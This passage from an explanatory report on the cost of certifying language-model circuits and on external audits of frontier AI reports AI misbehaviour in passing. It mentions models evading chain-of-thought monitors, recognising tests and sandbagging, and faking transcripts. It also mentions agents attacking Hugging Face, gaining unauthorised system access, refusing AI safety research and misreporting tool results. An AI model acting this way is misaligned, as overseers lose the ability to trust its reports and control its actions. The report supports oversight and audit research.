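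The figure of 1,000 interventions for a witness is a guess. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sets certified in the trials took between 100 and about 14,000 interventions. The figure of two interventions per excluded set is better supported, since the average for pairs was between 2.00 and 2.03. A few sets close to the threshold would add little to the total. For example, a pair that nearly suffices belongs to 5,118 sets of three, and running 1,000 interventions on each would add only 5 million to the 45 billion.

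Finding a witness takes longer than certifying it. In the trials, the search and the initial estimates used about 8 million interventions, while the 220 certificates used 335,000. On the larger model, the same search would take about 15 minutes of GPU time, about half of it spent measuring every head on 256 pairs. Attribution patching could rank the heads in about 18 seconds instead, but it might miss a saturated head.

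With eight GPUs, and copying only at the last token, excluding all pairs would take about 20 minutes and excluding all sets of three about 23 days. Excluding all sets of four would be impractical, because it would take roughly 80 years and 14 times as much computation as training Chinchilla.

#### Mechanisms that act on few prompts

A threshold of 0.9 excludes only sets that work on almost every prompt. It would miss a pair of heads that controls the answer on 30% of prompts, which is the kind of pair an auditor looking for a rare trigger cares about. Showing that no pair has a success rate of 5% or more takes at least 59 failures in a row for each pair, and a limit of 1% takes at least 299. Even with copying only at the last token, testing all pairs at the 1% limit would take about 16 days of GPU time, compared with 2.5 hours at the 0.9 threshold. Any pair that succeeded once would need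 more trials.

#### Many behaviours

Searching for and certifying one witness for each of 1,000 behaviours would take about 11 days of GPU time. With last-token copying, excluding every head individually for each behaviour would take an hour, excluding every pair would take 106 days, and excluding every set of three would take about 500 years.

These figures allow a 5% chance of error for each claim, so an audit with 1,000 claims could contain up to 50 false ones on average. To keep the chance of any error in the audit at 5%, the auditor must limit the chance of error for each claim to 0.005%. The minimum number of trials for a witness then rises by a factor of 3.3, and each excluded set needs five failures instead of two. At this limit, excluding all pairs for 1,000 behaviours would take about 265 days.

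#### Long transcripts

On a transcript of 100,000 tokens, one run takes about 68 seconds. A witness claim with 1,000 trials would need about 38 hours of GPU time, and the auditor would also need matched pairs of transcripts.

If the auditor copies heads only at the last token and stores everything before it, excluding all pairs would take just over seven hours, about three times as long as with short prompts. The stored keys and values would fill about 260 gigabytes per transcript. But the decision the auditor cares about may happen thousands of tokens before the end. Copying heads at every token would take about 8 days for single heads and 56 years for pairs. If the auditor treats each head at each position as a separate component, excluding them one at a time would take about 2,200 years, or several hundred years if each run restarted at the point of the patch.

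### Proofs that cover every input in a region

These certificates concern average success, so the mechanism can still fail on particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the outputs of a circuit and its model never differ by more than a set amount on any input in a continuous region. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then bound the difference using a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. They search for a circuit greedily, as ACDC does, but remove a part only if the proof still holds without it.

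They tested this on small image classifiers and on a network that guides aircraft on runways. In most cases, each region consisted of small pixel changes around three images. The table compares their circuits with circuits checked only on sampled inputs, which took less than a second each.

| Images | Parts in the network | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time to find a proved circuit |
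|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger. But the digit network has 10,479 parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model has almost seven million times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

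Their work also shows that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that at least one part of the circuit is essential. A stronger one is that removing any single part breaks the circuit, although removing two parts together might still leave a working one. A still stronger one is that no group of parts can be removed without breaking the circuit. Even then, a smaller circuit made from different parts may exist, and ruling this out means excluding every smaller set of parts.

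Hadad and colleagues offer a shortcut for that last case by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal alone breaks the behaviour. Every working circuit includes at least one member of each blocking set. In the three-component example from the previous section, suppose a circuit needs a faithfulness of at least 0.95. Removing C lowers faithfulness to 0.9, and removing A and B together lowers it to 0.1. Every sufficiently faithful circuit therefore contains C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two parts.

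In a large model, an auditor who found five blocking pairs with no heads in common could conclude that every faithful circuit needs at least five heads, without testing the 29 trillion sets of four. But the argument works only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This may not hold, because language models contain components that suppress the correct answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds under certain conditions on their regions, but they leave statistical versions of their guarantees to future work.

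### Circuits that survive changes to the prompt set

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the edges that it selects in almost every subset. With 99.9% confidence, no combination of up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the prompt set would change the decision on those edges, where

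$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the share of subsets that must agree and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of leaving out each prompt. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, the guarantee covers 50 changes.

The researchers tested image models and GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to score the language model's edges. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG at the same accuracy. On a harder version with distracting text added to the test prompts, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The guarantee of 50 changes comes from a task with 100 prompts, so at a deletion rate of 99%, subsets contained one prompt on average. In effect, the method kept the edges that EAP-IG selected for nearly every prompt when each was scored alone.

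Like other stability checks, this certificate adds little compute if the software saves the scores for each prompt. On an image model, using 1,000 subsets took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run. For Chinchilla's 39.7 million edges and 500 prompts, the saved scores would take up about 79 gigabytes. Anani and colleagues have not yet tested larger language models.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the discovery method's choices. If gradients underestimate a saturated head's effect on every prompt, the method will always omit that head's edges, and the omission will be certified as stable.

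### What a certificate leaves out

A statistical certificate covers only the prompts that the auditor's procedure could have drawn. In the trials on seven models, the prompts came from a limited set of sentence templates with different names, places or countries, so the certified claims do not extend to names in a legal contract or a conversation in another language. An auditor with 500 handwritten pairs can test a set on all 500 to get its exact success rate, and doesn't need a certificate for those pairs alone. To make a claim about a wider population, the auditor needs a way to draw new prompts from it.

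Excluding every pair of heads also leaves MLP neurons and learned features untested. The same certificates would work for these units, but there are far more of them than heads. With last-token copying, excluding Chinchilla's 2.6 million neurons one at a time would take about half an hour of GPU time, but excluding all pairs would take 76 years. Combinations of heads and neurons would add more sets to exclude.

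A witness claim doesn't rule out backups either. Once the auditor finds one set that suffices, there is no statistical reason to look for another. A failed search doesn't show that no such set exists. The search in the trials built its sets from the heads with the largest individual effects, so it could miss heads that work only in combination. Exclusion claims cover such combinations, but only up to the size the auditor is able to test.

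Retraining can also make a certificate out of date. In one of the GPT-2 models, the smallest sufficient set at a threshold of 0.95 grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 98%. An auditor would have to repeat the trials after each update, even if the model's answers looked the same.

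## What audits of frontier models have done with internal evidence

The largest model in the certification trials had 7.6 billion parameters, and the researchers could run it as often as they liked. Only the developer can run a closed frontier model that freely. Anthropic has begun to include internal evidence in its pre-release assessments. Outside reviewers in 2026 worked from the documents, transcripts and data that developers agreed to share.

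### Internal evidence in developers' documents

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists three interpretability methods that the company tried in its alignment assessment, which looks for sabotage, deception and other unwanted behaviour. The methods were sparse autoencoder features; activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; and attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams for a single prompt.

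Anthropic describes these methods as experimental, practical tools for understanding specific behaviours. The assessment's case studies include misreported tool results, unexpected language switches and refusals to help with AI safety research. Finding a circuit that explains a behaviour testers have already noticed can be useful, but it is a much smaller job than searching the model for mechanisms nobody has noticed.

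Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. The card also describes tests in which Anthropic inhibited Opus 4.6's internal representations of this awareness. These included automated behavioural audits, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge, which can help show whether the intervention damaged the model more generally.

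Like activation patching, this experiment changes something inside the model and measures the result. But it starts from a proposed representation, so it needs few runs and leaves the rest of the model unexamined. If a second representation also encodes that the model is being tested, inhibiting the first may change little.

Other internal evidence in the card is observational. In the section on model welfare, Anthropic examined emotion-related features that were active while Opus 4.6 struggled with its reasoning. An active feature may reflect the difficulty without influencing what the model does next, and researchers can find out whether it has an influence only by intervening on it.

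Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training. Most results in the system card come from the final snapshot, but some examples of behaviour come from earlier ones. If a circuit test was run on an earlier snapshot, an auditor would need to repeat it on the released model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such evidence fits into a safety argument. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

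Circuit evidence would have to cover a great deal to support the claim about unnoticed misalignment. A graph of one refusal shows how the model refused that request, but it doesn't rule out a harmful mechanism that acts on a few other prompts.

Recent findings at OpenAI have made two kinds of behavioural evidence less reliable. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The blogger thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, though monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now.

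### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a network that is easier to interpret, then traces how one feature activates the next.

The replacement is called a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

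$$a^{\ell} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the input to the MLP block in layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features. The function $\phi$ sets weak features to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the block. Training reduces the prediction error while keeping few features active.

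Once the transcoder exists, the researcher builds a graph for one prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Run the transcoder and note which features are active.
3. Add an error node for each MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the predicted one.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes.
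5. Calculate the contribution along every edge.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer, and group features with similar meanings.
7. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the weights along all the linear paths from one to the other. Unlike attribution patching, this is not a tangent to a curve, because holding the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed has removed the curvature between features. The approximation lies in the replacement itself.

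Suppose a model completes the prompt "The currency used in Barcelona is the" with "euro". A feature that promotes "euro" has an input of 5.0, of which 3.0 comes from features for Spain, 1.5 from features for currency and 0.5 from an error node. The Spain features supply 60% of the input. If the word "Barcelona" supplies 80% of the Spain features' input, its influence on the "euro" feature through them is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

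To prune the graph, the software calculates this kind of influence along every path. It takes the absolute size of each contribution, divides by the total entering the same node, and collects the results in a matrix $\bar{A}$. The total influence over paths of all lengths is

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

The sum has a finite number of terms because no path runs backwards through the layers. The researcher then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence, such as 80%.

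The last step is to test the diagram. In the example, the researcher could switch off the Spain features, switch on features for Japan, and see whether the answer becomes "yen". If it stays "euro", either the diagram is wrong or another part of the model also supplies the country. Each test takes about one forward pass, as an ordinary patch does.

An attribution graph doesn't need a corrupted prompt, so it can include features that a matched pair of prompts would hide because they respond the same way to both, such as the currency features here.

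### Training cost and cost per graph

The developer trains the transcoder once for each version of the model, and each graph then takes much less compute than that training. The following estimates assume a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, the GPU speed used earlier, 131,072 features per layer (16 times the width of the residual stream), and 1 billion training tokens. Real training runs may use more features and more tokens.

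| | A separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 172 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| Storage at 16-bit precision | 344 gigabytes | 7.1 terabytes |
| GPU time for training | 34 days | 1.7 years |

Both versions have more parameters than the 70-billion-parameter model they describe. The cross-layer version is so large because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it can write to. Software that skips the output weights of inactive features could, at best, cut training time for either version to about three weeks, but it would still have to store all the parameters.

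Even 1.7 years of GPU time is less than 4% of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so a developer has enough compute for it. An outside auditor needs the developer's transcoder or enough access to record activations for a billion tokens. If the developer retrains the model, the old transcoder may no longer fit the model, and the auditor should measure its errors again before using it.

The compute needed to build a graph depends on how many features are active. With ten active per layer at each position, a 50-token prompt has 40,000 active features. Tracing each feature's inputs takes a partial backward pass through the fixed attention paths, skipping the MLP blocks. All 40,000 passes take about half a minute of GPU time, so training the separate transcoders takes about as much compute as building 100,000 graphs for short prompts.

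Longer prompts have more active features, and each feature has more earlier positions to trace. Tracing time therefore grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, from about three hours for 1,024 tokens to more than three years for 100,000. On a long transcript, a researcher can trace only the features that seem most important to one decision.

Researcher time may limit an audit before GPU time does. If a researcher needs two hours to interpret each graph, 500 graphs take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, while the GPUs run for less than four hours. AI systems can interpret some of the graphs, but the auditor then has to check their interpretations.

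### What the replacement leaves unexplained

Error nodes keep the graph's totals correct but have no interpretation, and their influence can accumulate along a chain. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of five steps, only 59% of the final influence traces back through features to the prompt.

The graph also treats the attention weights as given. It can show that a head carried information from the word "Barcelona" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to that word. This is a serious gap for an auditor studying a hidden trigger, who may mainly need to know what made a head attend to it. Attribution patching with the repair for queries and keys can help answer that question.

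Features that are inactive on a prompt don't appear in its graph. If a model has a second mechanism that switches refusals off only when a certain phrase appears, a graph of an ordinary refusal will not include it. The graph also won't show a backup that becomes active only after the main route is disabled. The intervention tests may reveal the backup, because the behaviour will continue after they disable the main route.

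A transcoder can also predict an MLP block's output accurately while computing it differently. The original model and the replacement model may therefore agree on ordinary text but diverge when a researcher changes their activations. This is another reason to run the interventions in the original model, since the results of a test in the replacement would include the replacement's errors.

### Trading access for data and compute

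Outside auditors have to negotiate for the access these methods need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much extra data or compute can make up for less access. For each of three tasks, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied access, data and compute separately.

Access ranged from the model's final output to its output scores and then to an increasing number of its hidden layers. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe, which ranged from 500 to 200,000. None of the tasks was circuit discovery.

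| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detect lies | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little need to examine the model's internals.

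On the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes given only the classifier's prediction stayed at about 0.5 in detecting a swapped response, however much data and compute they used. The output score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may retain details that later layers have lost.

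This result is relevant to audits of closed models, where the developer runs the experiments and reports the numbers. Goyal and colleagues argue that it is harder to fabricate consistent activations across many layers than to change one output. An auditor who receives activations from several layers can check whether they match the stated prompt, if the probe is good enough and there are enough examples.

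The lie-detection experiments used transcripts in which the system prompt told a model either to be truthful or to deceive. Adding the last hidden layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes using no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes using one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

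The value of access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access raised these scores by 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. An auditor of the Mistral model would therefore get too little access under a rule based on tests of Gemma.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies missing from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied under pressure by choosing a wrong answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data usually led to slightly worse results on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they had seen.

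These exchange rates don't carry over to circuit discovery. The probes only read activations, but patching also requires changing them, and attribution patching requires gradients too. More transcripts can't replace either kind of access. Circuit discovery also uses compute differently, mainly to run the audited model rather than to train a probe with a few thousand parameters. Goyal and colleagues intend their framework to be reused for other tasks, so a researcher could apply it to circuits by varying the number of patches and measuring how many known components an auditor finds.

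### What outside reviewers had to work with

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation that followed as the only external one, and cite it as an example of how limited auditors' authority is. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could answer only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

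METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its investigation in more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice and supplied more data. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. It used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly because it had to rely on AI agents to read the material. The agents doing this reading made errors that the team took some time to notice.

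OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore patch the model or rerun it under other conditions. Internal evidence would have been most useful for determining how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, but the seven questions left out both.

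The length of the incident's transcripts was a bigger obstacle than money. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $400,000 would pay for about 15 years of GPU time. That is many times what an auditor would need to exclude every pair of heads for 1,000 behaviours in a model the size of Chinchilla, if the prompts were short and the auditor copied only at the last token. But the incident's transcripts were long. One forward pass over a million tokens would take about an hour, so patching each of the 5,120 heads once on a transcript of that length would take about seven months.

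The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants researchers conducting thorough investigations to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. An auditor of circuits would also need permission to alter activations while the model runs.

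METR had different levels of access for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report and other materials. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report. They call their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

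Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They took on the review before Anthropic announced its new terms for independent evaluators, so they did not have the access it describes. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers who have only a report can check whether a conclusion follows from the experiments described, but they can't rerun an intervention, try other prompts or look for components that the developer's search missed.

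A November review involved more access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of the same assessment and drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact such data, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

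| Assessment | Time and people | Material | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Six days, three people | Transcripts, messages, interviews and API credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Misalignment review, October | Three authors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Automated research review, November | 11 weeks, four people | Private risk report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose it |

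Eleven weeks would be long enough for a serious circuit study of a few behaviours. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. A full account of a circuit could raise the same concern, since it would reveal the model's dimensions and perhaps something of how it works. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, though such arrangements depend on company policy.

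### Reporting what a search covered

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a behavioural search for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Only while gathering material for METR did it discover that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

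Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This has the same structure as screening and verification in a circuit search. A reader can see how many items each stage covered, and the missed incident shows that the second stage cannot catch a false negative from the first. A report on circuits could similarly state how many components the developer scored, how many it patched and on how many prompts, and how large the effects of the components it did not patch could be.

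Researchers have proposed standards that would help. Lan and colleagues, for example, recommend testing several sets of prompts. Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, data and compute together for each objective. They also cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would record the type and level of access behind an evaluation. For circuits, the card should distinguish permission to read activations from permission to change them, and identify the model snapshot tested.

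These disclosures would not reveal the circuit itself. A developer could state that it patched 5,000 of 10 million features on 200 prompts without saying what any feature does. Reviewers could then distinguish a search that failed from one that covered very little.

### The dispute over internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests cannot rule out hidden objectives. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist raised a similar problem with the system card for Claude Opus 4, asking whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. The writer strongly doubts that the model was dangerous, but says that little of this confidence comes from evidence in the card.

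METR estimates that agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. That result favours deeper access in general, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the model's internals rather than the training data.

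A safety claim doesn't have to depend on a model's motives. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without being caught, its hidden objectives matter less, and auditors can test its capabilities through its behaviour. Anthropic argues partly this way in its August report, whose first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and a model that recognises tests might deliberately perform badly on them.

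Another objection to reporting standards for circuit evidence is that it may be too early for them. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies make few standardised claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A standard adopted now could give official approval to weak methods, and developers could satisfy it by filling in a form.

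That is a good reason not to set pass marks yet, but it doesn't count against disclosure. Researchers can't learn which circuit methods work on frontier models unless developers report what they tried, including searches that found nothing. Cotra also wants evidence about risk to be public, and argues that safety standards can't develop while outsiders must rely on judgements they can't inspect.

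Others may doubt that circuit tracing is the best use of an audit budget. The main findings about the Hugging Face attack came from reading transcripts and messages. Six days spent on attribution graphs might have explained a few decisions by a few agents and left the rest of the attack unexamined. Anthropic also found its four incidents by searching transcripts. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a small probe on one hidden layer detected familiar lies almost perfectly, without circuit tracing.

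The case for circuits is that they may generalize better than probes to new conditions. The lie-detection probes learned patterns that accompany certain lies, and their scores fell sharply on other lies. Intervening on a component tests whether it causes the behaviour, which gives an auditor better reason to expect it to matter on new prompts. That still needs testing, since Punzo and colleagues' circuits transferred only partly to related tasks. An auditor with little time would do better to search transcripts and train probes first, then use patching on the few behaviours where knowing the cause would change the conclusion.
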